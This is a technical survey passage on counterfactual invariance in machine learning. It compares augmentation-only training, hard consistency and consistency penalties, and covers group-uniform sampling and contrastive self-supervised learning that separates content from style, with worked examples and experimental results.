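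They also tested how imperfect counterfactuals affect this method, using simulated data in which the spurious attribute had eight values. Changing the attribute should have shifted some of the features by a known amount, but they made the shift too small. Accuracy fell more when the attribute and label were more strongly associated. Under strong association, though, the augmented model still did better than the alternatives they tested, even when the shifts were typically about a fifth of the correct size.

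One of those alternatives achieves independence without any transformation, by giving rare combinations more weight. Each example gets the weight P(y)P(z)/P(y, z), which is how common its combination would be under independence divided by how common it actually is. In the two-bit training data, this is about 0.56 when colour and label agree and 5 when they disagree. The method requires knowing Z for each example. Feder and colleagues point out that it can also need much more data, because a few examples have much of the weight. Here, the 10% of examples in which colour and label disagree would have half the total weight.

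Akbar and colleagues saw a similar gradual effect in simulations of a linear model with 32 features and a hidden common cause. Their estimates of the causal effect improved as they added stronger noise along directions that do not affect the outcome. Raising the flip rate from 0 towards 0.5 likewise weakens the dependence on colour with each increase, but removes it only at 0.5.

### What "purely spurious" rules out

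The other condition on augmentation-only training concerns features that depend on Z and the label together. We can isolate it by replacing the colour bit with X₃ = Y·Z and setting Z to +1 for every original input. This is the published proof's assumption of a single value z₀, so the previous example's problem cannot arise.

Flipping the sign of X₃ has the same effect as changing Z, so the flip preserves the label and enumerates both outcomes. In the original data, X₃ equals Y. If the program flips X₃ with probability 0.1, the new value of Z is independent of the label, but X₃ still equals Y 90% of the time. X₃ therefore predicts Y better than X₁ does, so the best classifier predicts Y from X₃ and is not invariant.

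The assumption that Z is purely spurious fails, because the label can be computed exactly from Z and X₃ together. The factorisation in the third step of the proof is therefore false. An input with X₃ = +1 always has the label +1 under do(Z = +1) and the label −1 under do(Z = −1). Averaging these with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 leaves a strong association between X₃ and the label.

Hard consistency avoids this difficulty because it requires the same representation for X₃ = +1 and X₃ = −1 at any flip rate above zero, so only X₁ remains. The resulting model has 75% accuracy because it can't use X₃, which predicted the label perfectly in training.

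A feature of this kind causes trouble only if the input does not also reveal Z. Suppose the input contains both X₂ = Z and X₃ = Y·Z. Changing Z flips both bits but leaves their product, which equals Y, unchanged. The product therefore belongs to the invariant part, and an invariant model may use it.

In Veitch and colleagues' film review example, the label is the star rating and Z is the genre. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, whether his name appears in a review depends on the combination of rating and genre. Adding reviews with other genres would not stop a model from using the name unless the proportions were right. If the rest of the review made the genre clear, the model could instead learn which combinations of actor and genre go with high ratings.

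### Uniform sampling over a group

Flipping X₃ half the time would also have solved the problem. The new X₃ would match the label 50% of the time and provide no information about it. This works because the flip and the identity form a group, and flipping with probability one half samples uniformly from it. Uniform sampling also works for any other finite group of transformations, whether or not Z is purely spurious.

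Let the program draw g uniformly from the group, independently of the input and its label, and let X̃ = gX be the copy. Now apply any fixed transformation h to the copy. The result is hgX. When g is uniform, so is hg, because multiplying by h only reorders the members of the group. The pair (hX̃, Y) therefore has the same distribution as (X̃, Y), and it follows that

P̃(Y = y | X̃ = x) = P̃(Y = y | X̃ = hx)

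for every h. The best prediction is thus the same at every point of an orbit. If the transformations also preserve the label and enumerate the potential outcomes, all potential outcomes of a unit lie in one orbit, and the predictor is counterfactually invariant.

It is also the best invariant predictor. Transforming an input moves it within its orbit and does not change its label, so the probability of a label given the orbit is the same in the original and augmented data. Hard consistency gives the same prediction, since consistent representations are those that depend only on the orbit. In both examples, the predicted log-odds are +1.10 or −1.10, depending on X₁.

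In the first two-bit example, when X₁ = +1, the ordinary classifier gives log-odds of 3.30 for X₂ = +1 and −1.10 for X₂ = −1. Their average is 1.10, which is exactly the invariant prediction. The match depends on the symmetry of the example. In general, if the loss is convex in the model's output, averaging that output over each orbit cannot increase the loss on uniformly augmented data, but the average may not be the best invariant predictor.

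Uniform sampling is common in the theory of augmentation. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) describes augmentation as averaging over orbits. Its CIFAR-10 experiment flips photographs horizontally with probability 0.5, which samples uniformly from a group of two elements, the flip and the identity. For infinite groups, such as the group of all rotations, the paper uses the Haar measure as the equivalent of a uniform distribution. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) identifies the Haar measure by the property used above, that g and gh have the same distribution for every fixed h.

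Chen and colleagues address a different question in their main results, because they assume that the transformed data, labels included, have at least approximately the same distribution as the original data. If this holds exactly, averaging over orbits reduces the variance of an estimate without changing its mean. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same assumption. A spurious association violates this assumption, since flipping the colours in the two-bit example changes how often they agree with the label from 90% to 10%.

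When the assumption holds only approximately, Chen and colleagues find that averaging reduces variance but introduces a bias that depends on how far the transformed data differ from the originals. For a spurious factor, some of this bias is intended. For example, a predictor that ignores colour is biased relative to the training distribution and has twice the training loss of one that uses colour.

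A distribution that is almost uniform, or uniform over only part of the group, generally does not give exact invariance. Suppose all the handwritten 7s in a training set are upright and all the 1s are tilted at 40 degrees, and a program rotates each digit by a random angle of up to 30 degrees either way. The 7s then lie between −30 and 30 degrees and the 1s between 10 and 70. Any digit at 50 degrees must be a 1, so the model can still use the angle. If the program instead draws the rotation uniformly from the full circle, every angle is equally likely for both digits.

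Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, proved that, for a finite group, averaging with equal weights over only some of its elements cannot guarantee exact invariance if the model is flexible enough. They also proved that unequal weights guarantee it exactly when the weighted average of every mode is zero, where the modes are the separate ways a function can vary within an orbit. A group of two has only one such mode, which equals 1 for doing nothing and −1 for flipping. If flipping has weight p, the condition is (1 − p) − p = 0, so p must be one half.

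The same factor appears in the two-bit example, where the correlation between X₂ and Y in the augmented data is 0.8(1 − 2p). Rotations by quarter turns have three modes. Using upright and upside-down copies in equal proportion removes two of them, but the third still lets a model distinguish vertical pages from sideways ones.

A sample of the group is enough for many purposes. In the estimation problems that Tahmasebi and colleagues study, the number of random transformations needed to match the error rate of full augmentation is about r/r_inv, where r is the dimension of the space of functions the model can represent and r_inv is the dimension of its invariant part. This number does not depend on the size of the group. Reusing one sample of transformations across all problems of the same kind increases the number needed by only a logarithmic factor.

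That stronger guarantee assumes that the function to be learned is invariant, and in the two-bit training data it is not. Functions of two bits form a four-dimensional space, and functions of X₁ alone form a two-dimensional subspace, so the formula suggests about two random transformations. Two independent draws from this group are the same half the time. When they are, the program would flip either nothing or everything, and the model would follow colour or its opposite however much data it had. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) raises the more general concern that, with a badly chosen distribution of transformations, the loss on augmented data can be a poor estimate of the true expected loss.

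The group argument does not apply to transformations that no other transformation can undo, such as darkening a photograph until details disappear. The proof for hard consistency never inverts a transformation and requires only that the allowed transformations can produce the relevant outcomes from the observed input.

### Differences with limited data

Even when both kinds of training have the same ideal solution, they can differ in how much data they need to approach it. Yang and colleagues compared them in linear regression with d features, N examples and noise of variance σ². The augmentation varied d_aug dimensions of the input without changing the expected outcome. The expected error beyond that of the true model was

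(d − d_aug)σ²/N under hard consistency, and (d − d_aug + d')σ²/N under augmentation-only training

where d' lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the augmentation.

Before fitting begins, hard consistency removes the dimensions that augmentation varies. Augmentation-only training still estimates coefficients for them, and label noise can make those estimates nonzero. One simulation had 30 features, 50 examples and noise of variance 1, and the augmentation varied 25 dimensions. For this setup, the formula gives an error of 0.1 for hard consistency and between 0.1 and 0.6 for augmentation-only training.

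*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, 2022) found a similar disadvantage using a general theory of how many examples a learner needs. Simply adding transformed copies to the training set is not optimal, even if some available model fits all the originals and copies. If no available model does, an algorithm must distinguish originals from copies to reach the best possible accuracy. Hard consistency can make this distinction by taking its labels from the originals and using the copies only to restrict the model.

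## Finite penalties and what experiments show

In practice, training only approximates hard consistency, using a penalty that has a finite weight λ and is computed on a limited number of pairs. The two-bit example from the previous section, in which X₁ is a digit's shape and X₂ its colour, shows the effect of a finite λ.

Suppose the model minimises its squared error plus λ times the squared difference between its outputs for a digit and for the same digit in the other colour. By symmetry, the best output has the form a·X₁ + b·X₂. Changing the colour changes this output by 2b, so the penalty equals 4λb². Setting the derivatives of the total to zero gives

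b = 0.6/(0.84 + 4λ) and a = 0.5 − 0.4b

| λ | Weight on shape, a | Weight on colour, b | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 75% |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0 | 75% |

The weight on colour shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ for large λ and never reaches zero at a finite λ. But the predicted label follows shape once a exceeds b, which happens at λ = 0.21. A moderate penalty can therefore restore accuracy while the model is still far from invariant.

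### Outputs or features, average or maximum

A consistency penalty can apply to the model's outputs or to its internal features, φ(X). If φ records shape and colour separately and the final layer gives colour no weight, changing the colour changes φ but not the outputs. If someone then reuses φ and trains a new final layer, that layer may use colour again.

Unless something else limits the weights, a network can shrink a squared-distance penalty on its features without becoming more consistent. For example, it can divide all its features by ten and multiply the weights of its final layer by ten. Its outputs stay the same, but the penalty falls by a factor of 100. Yang and colleagues state their theory for features but penalise predictions in their experiments.

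When each input has several copies, one can penalise either the average discrepancy or the largest. Suppose a model's output stays the same under nine transformations but changes by 1 under the tenth. The average squared discrepancy is 0.1 and the largest is 1. Adding more harmless transformations lowers the average and leaves the maximum unchanged. But if the tenth transformation is faulty and erases lesions, it determines the maximum. With finitely many transformations, the average and the maximum are zero for the same models, so the choice matters only for a finite λ.

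With a limited number of pairs, even an infinite λ enforces consistency only on the sampled inputs, so a flexible network could memorise those pairs and still respond to the lighting in other photographs. Yang and colleagues address this in their theorem on classification by requiring a margin, which means that the predictions for each sampled input and its copies must still agree after a small change to the network's parameters. For a fixed margin and network size, the probability that a new input has an inconsistent copy then falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of unlabelled examples.

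### Photographs of the same person

Pairs can come from existing data as well as from a program, since many collections contain several photographs of the same person. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen based a penalty on such groups in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017). They divide the causes of an image into core features, which relate to the label in the same way in every domain, and style features, such as brightness or posture, whose distribution may change. In their model, the label Y and the person's identity, ID, fully determine the core features, so photographs with the same Y and ID differ only in style.

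The penalty is the variance of the model's output within each group, averaged over the groups:

Ĉ = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Gⱼ|) Σ (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)²

Here m is the number of groups, Gⱼ is the set of photographs in group j, the inner sum runs over those photographs, and μⱼ is the model's mean output on them. For classification, f is the log-odds. Training minimises the average loss plus λĈ. A photograph with no known partner forms its own group and adds nothing to the sum.

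In a group of two, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the outputs. So if each group contains an image and its transformed copy, Ĉ is the usual consistency penalty with a different scale. Ĉ averages over all groups, including single photographs, so 200 pairs among 10,000 groups produce only 2% of the penalty they would produce on their own, and λ has to be larger to compensate.

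The assumption about core features fails if they change while Y and ID stay the same. Two photographs of one eye, taken five years apart, may both show retinopathy but with different lesions. The penalty would then discourage the model from using the lesions. Augmented copies of a single photograph avoid this problem, but they cover only style changes that a program can imitate.

### Unlimited shifts and an infinite penalty

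Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's Theorem 1 concerns logistic regression, in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the pixel values, xᵀθ. It assumes that an image is the sum of a part that depends on the core features and a part WS, where S contains q style variables and the matrix W gives their effects on the pixels. A new domain may shift S by any amount. Without the penalty, the worst-case loss over such shifts is infinite with probability one. With an infinite penalty weight λ, this loss approaches its lowest achievable value as the training set grows.

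The proof uses the fact that shifting the style variables by Δ changes the log-odds by θᵀWΔ. Unless θᵀW = 0, a large enough shift can make the model arbitrarily confident in a wrong label, so the logistic loss can grow without limit. Ordinary training almost never makes θᵀW exactly zero, because of chance variation in the data.

With infinite λ, two photographs x and x' in the same group must have equal log-odds, so (x − x')ᵀθ = 0, where x − x' = W(S − S'). If the groups contain q pairs whose differences are linearly independent, where q is the number of style variables, then θᵀW = 0. Three such pairs are therefore enough for three style variables, however many pixels the image has.

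| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Style has a linear effect on the pixels | Rotation and movement; a lamp that multiplies brightness, unless one first takes logarithms of the pixel values |
| Style varies in every direction within each combination of label and identity | A clinic in which the lamp is always on |
| W has full rank | Two style variables with identical effects on the image |
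| There are at least q grouped examples, where a pair counts as one | Data with fewer pairs than style variables |
| λ is infinite | Every penalty used in practice |

Linearity also explains why the pairs need not cover every style value. A linear model's response to a change in brightness is proportional to the size of the change, so pairs that differ slightly in brightness are enough to determine its response to larger differences. A neural network's response need not be proportional, so it needs the fuller coverage that enumeration provides.

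Because the theorem puts no limit on the shift, a style weight of one millionth is enough to make the loss of ordinary training infinite. The theorem does not imply that such a model would do badly under realistic shifts.

### How large a shift a finite penalty covers

Theorem 2 covers small shifts and finite λ. It measures the size of a shift, ξ, by its average square, in units of the style's variance within groups. With one style variable, a shift of half a standard deviation has ξ = 0.25. The penalty, C, is now the standard deviation of the loss within a group, averaged over groups. To first order,

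worst-case loss ≈ average training loss + √ξ · C

Setting λ = √ξ protects against style shifts of size ξ, meaning √ξ standard deviations, so a shift of half a standard deviation calls for λ = 0.5. This works because the loss changes in proportion to small changes in style. If one standard deviation of style changes the loss by g, the loss has a standard deviation of about g within the group, and a shift of √ξ standard deviations raises the loss by at most √ξ·g.

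The approximation holds only if the average loss varies smoothly as the style shifts, and if both the shift and the variation within groups are small. It therefore gives no guarantee for a large change, such as switching a lamp off. It also describes the average over the whole population, whereas training uses a finite sample.

The formula also requires the limit on the size of the shift to hold within each group, whereas Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen limit it on average over the groups. Under an average limit, a shift can concentrate on the groups where the loss is most sensitive. If there are two equally common groups and only one is sensitive to style, the largest first-order increase is √2 times the one in the formula.

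An earlier version of the paper gives an exact result for linear regression with squared error. Suppose a new domain adds independent noise to the style, with κ² times the style's within-group variance in training. The noise raises the expected squared error by κ² times the within-group variance of the output, which is the penalty with λ = κ². Training with λ = 4 therefore minimises the worst-case error when the added noise has up to twice the style's within-group standard deviation in training.

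These results show that the best λ depends on the size of future shifts, which cannot be estimated from the training data. Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data from the same domain would undo the benefit of the penalty. In the two-bit example, this accuracy is 90% at λ = 0 and 75% at any λ above 0.21. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest taking the largest λ that does not raise the validation loss considerably, and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat subjective.

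### Glasses, rotated digits and grey elephants

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's main experiments, from 2017 to 2019, used small convolutional networks with a few layers. In one experiment, the network had to detect whether a person was wearing glasses. They compressed the photographs of people with glasses more strongly, so that poor image quality predicted glasses. The training set had 20,000 photographs, and the penalty used 5,000 grouped examples, all with glasses.

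Ordinary training gave an error of 2% on new photographs with the same association and 65% on photographs with the association reversed. When the penalty was applied to groups of photographs of the same person, the errors were 13% and 28%. When each group instead contained the same photograph at two levels of compression, the error under the reversed association fell to 13%. Photographs of the same person also differ in pose and background, so they isolate image quality less well.

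Adding the recompressed copies without the penalty made hardly any difference. All the copies were low-quality images of people with glasses, so quality still predicted the label. The previous section described this failure of augmentation-only training, which occurs when the new value of Z depends on the label.

The penalised network also did better on the reversed test than its training pairs could guarantee. Both photographs in a pair were heavily compressed, but the test included sharp photographs of people with glasses. The network's insensitivity to image quality must therefore have extended beyond the range covered in training.

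A similar experiment with brightness compared three ways of forming groups. Grouping copies of the same photograph worked best, followed by grouping photographs of the same person. Grouping different people with the same label gave results much closer to those of ordinary training. Most of the benefit therefore came from matching individuals rather than merely from making outputs within a class more alike.

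Another experiment trained a classifier to tell men from women using 16,982 photographs in which most of the men wore glasses and most of the women did not. Only 500 of the photographs were grouped examples, and with so few, it mattered which classes they came from. When half of them showed men, the penalty reduced the error from 38.5% to 24.1% when the association was reversed. When all of them showed men, it reduced that error from 49.4% to 35.7%.

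In this experiment, the penalty also made the network far more consistent on new people, though it was still much less consistent on them than on its training pairs. With balanced groups, the penalty reduced the variance of the output within groups from 22.8 to 0.01 on the training data. For people not in the training set, the variance was 1.6 for women and 0.9 for men, compared with 74 and 31 under ordinary training. Part of the reduction may come from smaller outputs overall.

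Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested data augmentation by adding 200 copies, rotated by 35 to 70 degrees, to a training set of 10,000 handwritten digits. On rotated test digits, the error was 22% when they treated the copies as ordinary training examples and 10% when they added the penalty. The penalised network had the lower error at every number of copies they tried, from 100 to 5,000, and ordinary augmentation needed many more copies to reach the same error. With only 1,000 original digits, the penalty also improved accuracy on upright digits.

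The penalty can help with even fewer pairs. In one experiment, the task was to distinguish children from adults in drawings of stick figures, and the children moved more in the training data. With 50 grouped examples among 20,000 drawings, the penalty reduced the error from 41% to 9% on test drawings in which the adults moved more. With 20 grouped examples, the results varied widely between runs.

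Another experiment used 1,850 photographs of elephants and horses, including greyscale copies of 250 elephants. Ordinary training gave an error of 24% on unaltered test photographs and about 53% when the elephants were reddish brown and the horses grey. With the penalty, the error was about 30% on both, which was about six percentage points worse on the unaltered photographs, where grey remained a good clue. The greyscale copies differed little from the originals, because elephants are nearly grey already, but they still made the network much less dependent on colour.

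### The worst-case penalty and generated images

Wang and colleagues call their training method RICE. It minimises

E[L(h(X), Y)] + λ₀ · E[max D(h(X), h(T(X)))]

where h is the model, L the loss, D the discrepancy between two outputs, and the maximum is over the available transformations T. The update rule printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of the penalty: followed literally, it would increase the discrepancy.

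The first test of RICE used the coloured digits from the earlier discussion of causal essential sets, with the white-on-black original as each digit's only copy. In training, each class had two possible digit colours and two possible background colours, but in the test set all colours were random. RICE reached 96.9% accuracy. Ordinary training on the same coloured and white digits reached 13.3%, where guessing would give 10%, and the best of five other methods reached 28.1%.

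The theorem does not guarantee this result, because the pairs cover only the colours that occur with each class. Suppose the 3s were red or blue in training and the 7s green or yellow. A network could classify coloured digits by colour and white ones by shape. It would label every training image correctly and give each coloured digit the same output as its white original, so its penalty would be zero. In the test, it would label a red 7 as a 3. Ruling out this network would require a pair that contains a red 7.

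Ordinary training seems to have produced a solution of this kind, but training with the penalty did not. Presumably the penalty influenced which features the network learned. Early in training, when the network's outputs are still uncertain, features that the coloured and white versions share reduce both the loss and the penalty. The 96.9% is therefore evidence about how networks learn as well as about the constraint.

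The next tests used PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Wang and colleagues trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth. To make copies, they used CycleGAN, an image generator that learns to translate between two styles without matched examples. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, already trained on ImageNet. They also trained it on the same generated images without the penalty:

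| Test style | Ordinary training | Generated images, no penalty | Generated images and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.2% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Paintings | 84.7% | 84.9% | 87.8% |
| Cartoons | 80.8% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| Sketches | 79.3% | 80.5% | 84.7% |
| Average | 85.5% | 85.7% | 88.4% |

The generated images alone raised the average by 0.2 points, and the penalty added another 2.7. The second comparison is more reliable because Wang and colleagues ran both methods themselves, whereas they took the figures for ordinary training from an earlier benchmark study. The gain came even though some of the generated images were blurred and CycleGAN often added backgrounds when it turned a cartoon into a photograph.

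On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, average accuracy rose less, from 77.5% to 79.3%. One of the other methods reached 78.6%. Accuracy on the hardest collection rose from 64.3% to 69.2%. The four collections differ less obviously in style, so it is harder to say what the generator should change and what it should keep.

Wang and colleagues also compared RICE's penalty with two ways of training on the copies alone, one minimising the average loss over the transformations and the other the largest. As in the earlier example, the model had to estimate a triangle's area, and the triangle's direction was a misleading clue. With 1,000 training examples, ordinary training was the most accurate of the four methods when area and direction had a similar association in the training and test data, and the least accurate when the association was reversed. RICE had the lowest worst-case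 error, and its error stayed close to the unavoidable noise in every domain. However, in this simulation they replaced the maximum in the penalty with a weighted average that gives only slightly more weight to larger discrepancies, so the results are weak evidence about the value of a worst-case penalty.

### Copies as constraints or as training data

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* and Chen and colleagues' work on groups consider training on every possible augmented copy of each example. Yang and colleagues point out that training methods differ when copies are limited, which an analysis of that ideal case doesn't show. They extended their linear regression comparison from the previous section to networks with one hidden layer. When each example has one copy and augmentation varies all but one of the input's d dimensions, the bound on the error scales as 1/√N under hard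 consistency and as √(d/N) under augmentation-only training, where N is the number of examples.

One experiment compared training with and without the consistency penalty on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 10,000 labelled images and seven augmented copies of each. Augmentation-only training reached an accuracy of 69.4%. With the penalty, accuracy was 68.6% at λ = 1, about 70.5% at λ = 5 and λ = 10, and 68.7% at λ = 20, so the penalty improved accuracy only at the intermediate values. With λ = 10, one copy per image gave 70.1%, whereas augmentation-only training reached 69.3% with fifteen.

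Strong augmentation reversed the ranking. In this test, they applied several random changes to each copy in succession:

| Changes per copy | Augmentation-only | Penalty, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.56% | 70.66% |
| 2 | 69.32% | 70.65% |
| 5 | 69.97% | 70.01% |
| 10 | 69.66% | 68.95% |

After ten changes, some copies no longer show what the label describes. Yang and colleagues attribute the penalty's poor result to these copies, because the penalty forces the network to treat them like their originals.

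In their theory for linear regression, by contrast, the penalty handles faulty copies better than augmentation-only training does, provided λ is tuned. Augmentation-only training gives each copy the original label, so a copy that should have a different label introduces an error that more data cannot remove. The penalty does not assign labels to copies, so with the best λ its error goes to zero as N grows. The two results are compatible because λ stayed at 10 in the CIFAR-100 test at every augmentation strength.

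But the λ that minimises their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With enough data, the model can learn which features predict the label without the penalty. Shrinking λ is appropriate when the test data resemble the training data, as they do in these experiments, but not for a spurious factor. In the two-bit example, more data from the same domain only strengthens the evidence that colour predicts the label, so λ has to stay large however many examples there are.

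## Learning invariant representations without labels

In supervised training, the loss on the labels penalises a model that gives every photograph the same output. Without labels, only the consistency penalty is left, and a network can bring it to exactly zero by giving all photographs the same features, which researchers call collapse. They still want to train without labels, because a clinic could learn φ from a million unlabelled photographs and later fit small classifiers on top of it, one for retinopathy and perhaps another for glaucoma. Such self-supervised learning needs something besides the consistency penalty to keep information in the representation.

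### Ways to avoid collapse

Contrastive learning does this by comparing each photograph with others. A program makes two transformed copies of each of K photographs, and training rewards the network for matching the two copies of the same photograph. The usual loss for photograph i, called InfoNCE, is

−log [ exp(sim(φᵢ, φ′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(φᵢ, φ′ⱼ)/τ) ]

Here φᵢ and φ′ᵢ are the features of the two copies, sim measures their similarity, and the constant τ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. A constant network gives all K candidates the same similarity, so its loss is log K, or 6.9 for 1,000 photographs. The loss approaches zero only if copies of one photograph have much more similar features than copies of different photographs.

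Other methods need no such comparison, as von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) explain in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. Barlow Twins trains each feature to correlate perfectly between the two copies and different features not to correlate at all. This rules out constant features, which correlate with nothing. BYOL and SimSiam hold the features of one copy fixed while they update the network on the other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues left open why this avoids collapse, but they proved what an idealised form of contrastive learning recovers.

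### Content and style

They assume that an invertible function f produces each image x from hidden variables (c, s), and that a transformed copy is x̃ = f(c, s̃). The content c is whatever the transformations never change, and the style s is everything they may change. Because f is invertible, each image determines its content and style.

Two structural equations describe the hidden variables:

c = f_c(u_c) and s = f_s(c, u_s)

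where u_c and u_s are independent noise terms. Transforming an image amounts to keeping its noise terms and altering the equation for style, which gives a counterfactual version of the same image. If Z is the whole of s, the content is the invariant part of X, the only part that a counterfactually invariant representation can use.

Unlike Wang and Veitch's account of spurious factors, the second equation allows content to cause style, as when retinopathy affects the lighting. But it does not allow style to cause content, so if a dark room widens the pupil, pupil size must count as style along with the lighting.

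### Agreement plus maximum entropy

Von Kügelgen and colleagues' main theorem concerns a network with as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

E[‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖²] − H(φ(x))

where H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the outputs spread over the available space. According to the theorem, the minimum is reached only when φ(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The representation then contains all the information about the content and depends on nothing else, though h may mix the content variables with one another. This property is called block-identifiability. The theorem assumes that:

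- f is smooth and has a smooth inverse;
- content and style are continuous, and essentially every combination of them can occur;
- the transformations never change the content;
- each style variable has a positive probability of changing, alone or with others, and the new values of those that change cover a neighbourhood of the old ones;
- the number of content variables is known, data are unlimited, and training finds the true minimum.

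The proof first shows that the objective's minimum is zero. For outputs between 0 and 1, the entropy is at most zero, and it is zero only if the outputs are uniformly distributed, so the objective cannot fall below zero. A function of content alone can reach zero by replacing the first content variable with its percentile, the second with its percentile among cases with the same first variable, and so on. Every minimiser must therefore give an image and its copy the same output, and have uniformly distributed outputs.

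If such a minimiser depended on brightness at some point, one of its outputs would strictly increase or decrease with brightness over a small interval, because the minimiser is smooth. With positive probability, the original would lie in the upper half of such an interval and its copy in the lower half, so their outputs would differ. This contradicts exact agreement, and the same argument rules out dependence on any other style variable.

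Von Kügelgen and colleagues still need to show that h is invertible, which they infer from its uniform outputs. This inference is correct with one content variable, because a smooth function that rose and then fell would concentrate outputs near its turning point, so they would not be uniform. With two or more content variables, the inference can fail. A smooth map can overlap itself without folding, like a ribbon laid in a loop, and the overlapping densities can still add up to a uniform one. Two different contents would then share a representation, so h would not be invertible.

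This gap does not affect the exclusion of style. Another theorem in the same paper avoids the gap by requiring the whole network to be invertible and enforcing agreement only on the first outputs, one for each content variable. Invertibility rules out collapse and overlap, but it restricts the network's design and is hard to achieve for large images.

### Why small changes can be enough

Enumeration requires transformations that reach every potential outcome, but in von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, brightness changes of up to 1% are enough, provided that their size varies continuously. This works because every combination of content and style can occur in the training data. A slightly darkened photograph therefore resembles other originals, whose copies can be darker still, so agreement between representations extends step by step across the whole range of brightness.

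Earlier examples failed because the data had gaps. In one, the training digits were all upright, and in another, the photographs all had a brightness near either 40 or 100. The theorem's second assumption excludes both cases, and would also exclude a clinic whose lamp is always either fully on or off. The theorem therefore requires weaker assumptions about the transformations than enumeration does, but stronger ones about the data.

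The changes must also be able to go in every direction. Suppose a program always raises two style variables by the same random amount. The difference between them stays the same, so the network can keep this difference as though it were content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that image transformations often change several factors together in this way.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, they trained a network by contrastive learning and then tried to predict the hidden variables from its features. They scored the predictions by R², the share of variance explained. R² for content was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four settings. For style, it was 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when content caused style. The 0.80 is compatible with counterfactual invariance, because features that encode only content can still predict style when content causes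 it.

A network with too few outputs learned a compressed mixture of the content, while one with too many used the spare outputs to encode style, because this increased entropy.

### Computer-drawn objects

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also created Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-drawn scenes that each show an object from one of seven classes, such as teapots, hares and dragons. Ten further variables describe the object's position, rotation and hue, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background's hue. The object's position, rotation and hue depend on its class, and some of these also depend on the surroundings. Hares, for instance, tend to match the colours around them.

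This set-up allowed a direct comparison between transforming a finished image and redrawing the scene with some variables changed. The table gives the accuracy of predicting the class from the learned features, and R² for some of the other variables:

| How the copies differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
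| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Redrawn with new hues | 100% | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Large crops | 28% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 14% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Redrawn with new positions | 100% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Image rotation | 33% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Redrawn with new rotations | 100% | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
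| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Colour distortion removed information about hue and crops removed information about position, as intended. But each of the three image transformations, used alone, also removed most of the information about class, whereas redrawing always preserved it. With small crops, the features recorded the background's hue and almost nothing else, presumably because hue alone was enough to match most crops to their source, and class accuracy was no better than guessing among seven classes. Rotating the whole image also moved the object, so it removed information about the object's position as well as its rotation.

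Only crops and colour distortion together preserved the class reliably. In the last row of the table, the features predicted the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93, although that position is independent of class. This does not support von Kügelgen and colleagues' conclusion that class was the only content variable with these two augmentations.

Some content disappeared even when the scenes were redrawn. Class, positions and rotation were all content when the hues changed, and the network had enough outputs to represent them. Yet R² for the object's position along one axis fell from 0.88 in an earlier layer to only 0.15 in the final layer, so the network had computed this information and then discarded it. The theorem describes the true minimum with unlimited data, and training evidently did not reach that minimum.

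### Finer tasks as a substitute for labels

In *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) justify contrastive learning with a different causal argument. They assume that content and style are independent causes of the image and that only content affects the labels of later tasks. Since those labels are unknown, they train on a proxy task that makes finer distinctions than the later tasks do, which they call a refinement. For example, telling breeds apart is a refinement of telling cats from dogs. The finest refinement puts each image in its own class, as contrastive learning does.

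Their Theorem 1 states that if the probability of each fine class given φ(X) stays the same under every intervention on style, then so does the probability of each class in any coarser task. For example, the probability of "cat" is the sum of the probabilities of the individual cats, so it cannot change if none of them does.

This result guarantees stability but not accuracy, although Mitrovic and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that the representation generalises to later tasks. A constant representation meets the theorem's condition, and so does one that records all of the style as well as the content, because the label depends on content alone. Whether φ is useful depends on the rest of the training objective.

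Their method, ReLIC, adds a consistency penalty to the contrastive loss. For each image, the network gives a probability of matching each candidate, and the penalty is the KL divergence between these probabilities under different augmentations. If an image matches itself with probability 0.7 and two others with 0.2 and 0.1, and another augmentation swaps the last two, the contrastive loss stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.07. The penalty therefore also makes an image's similarity to other images consistent across augmentations.

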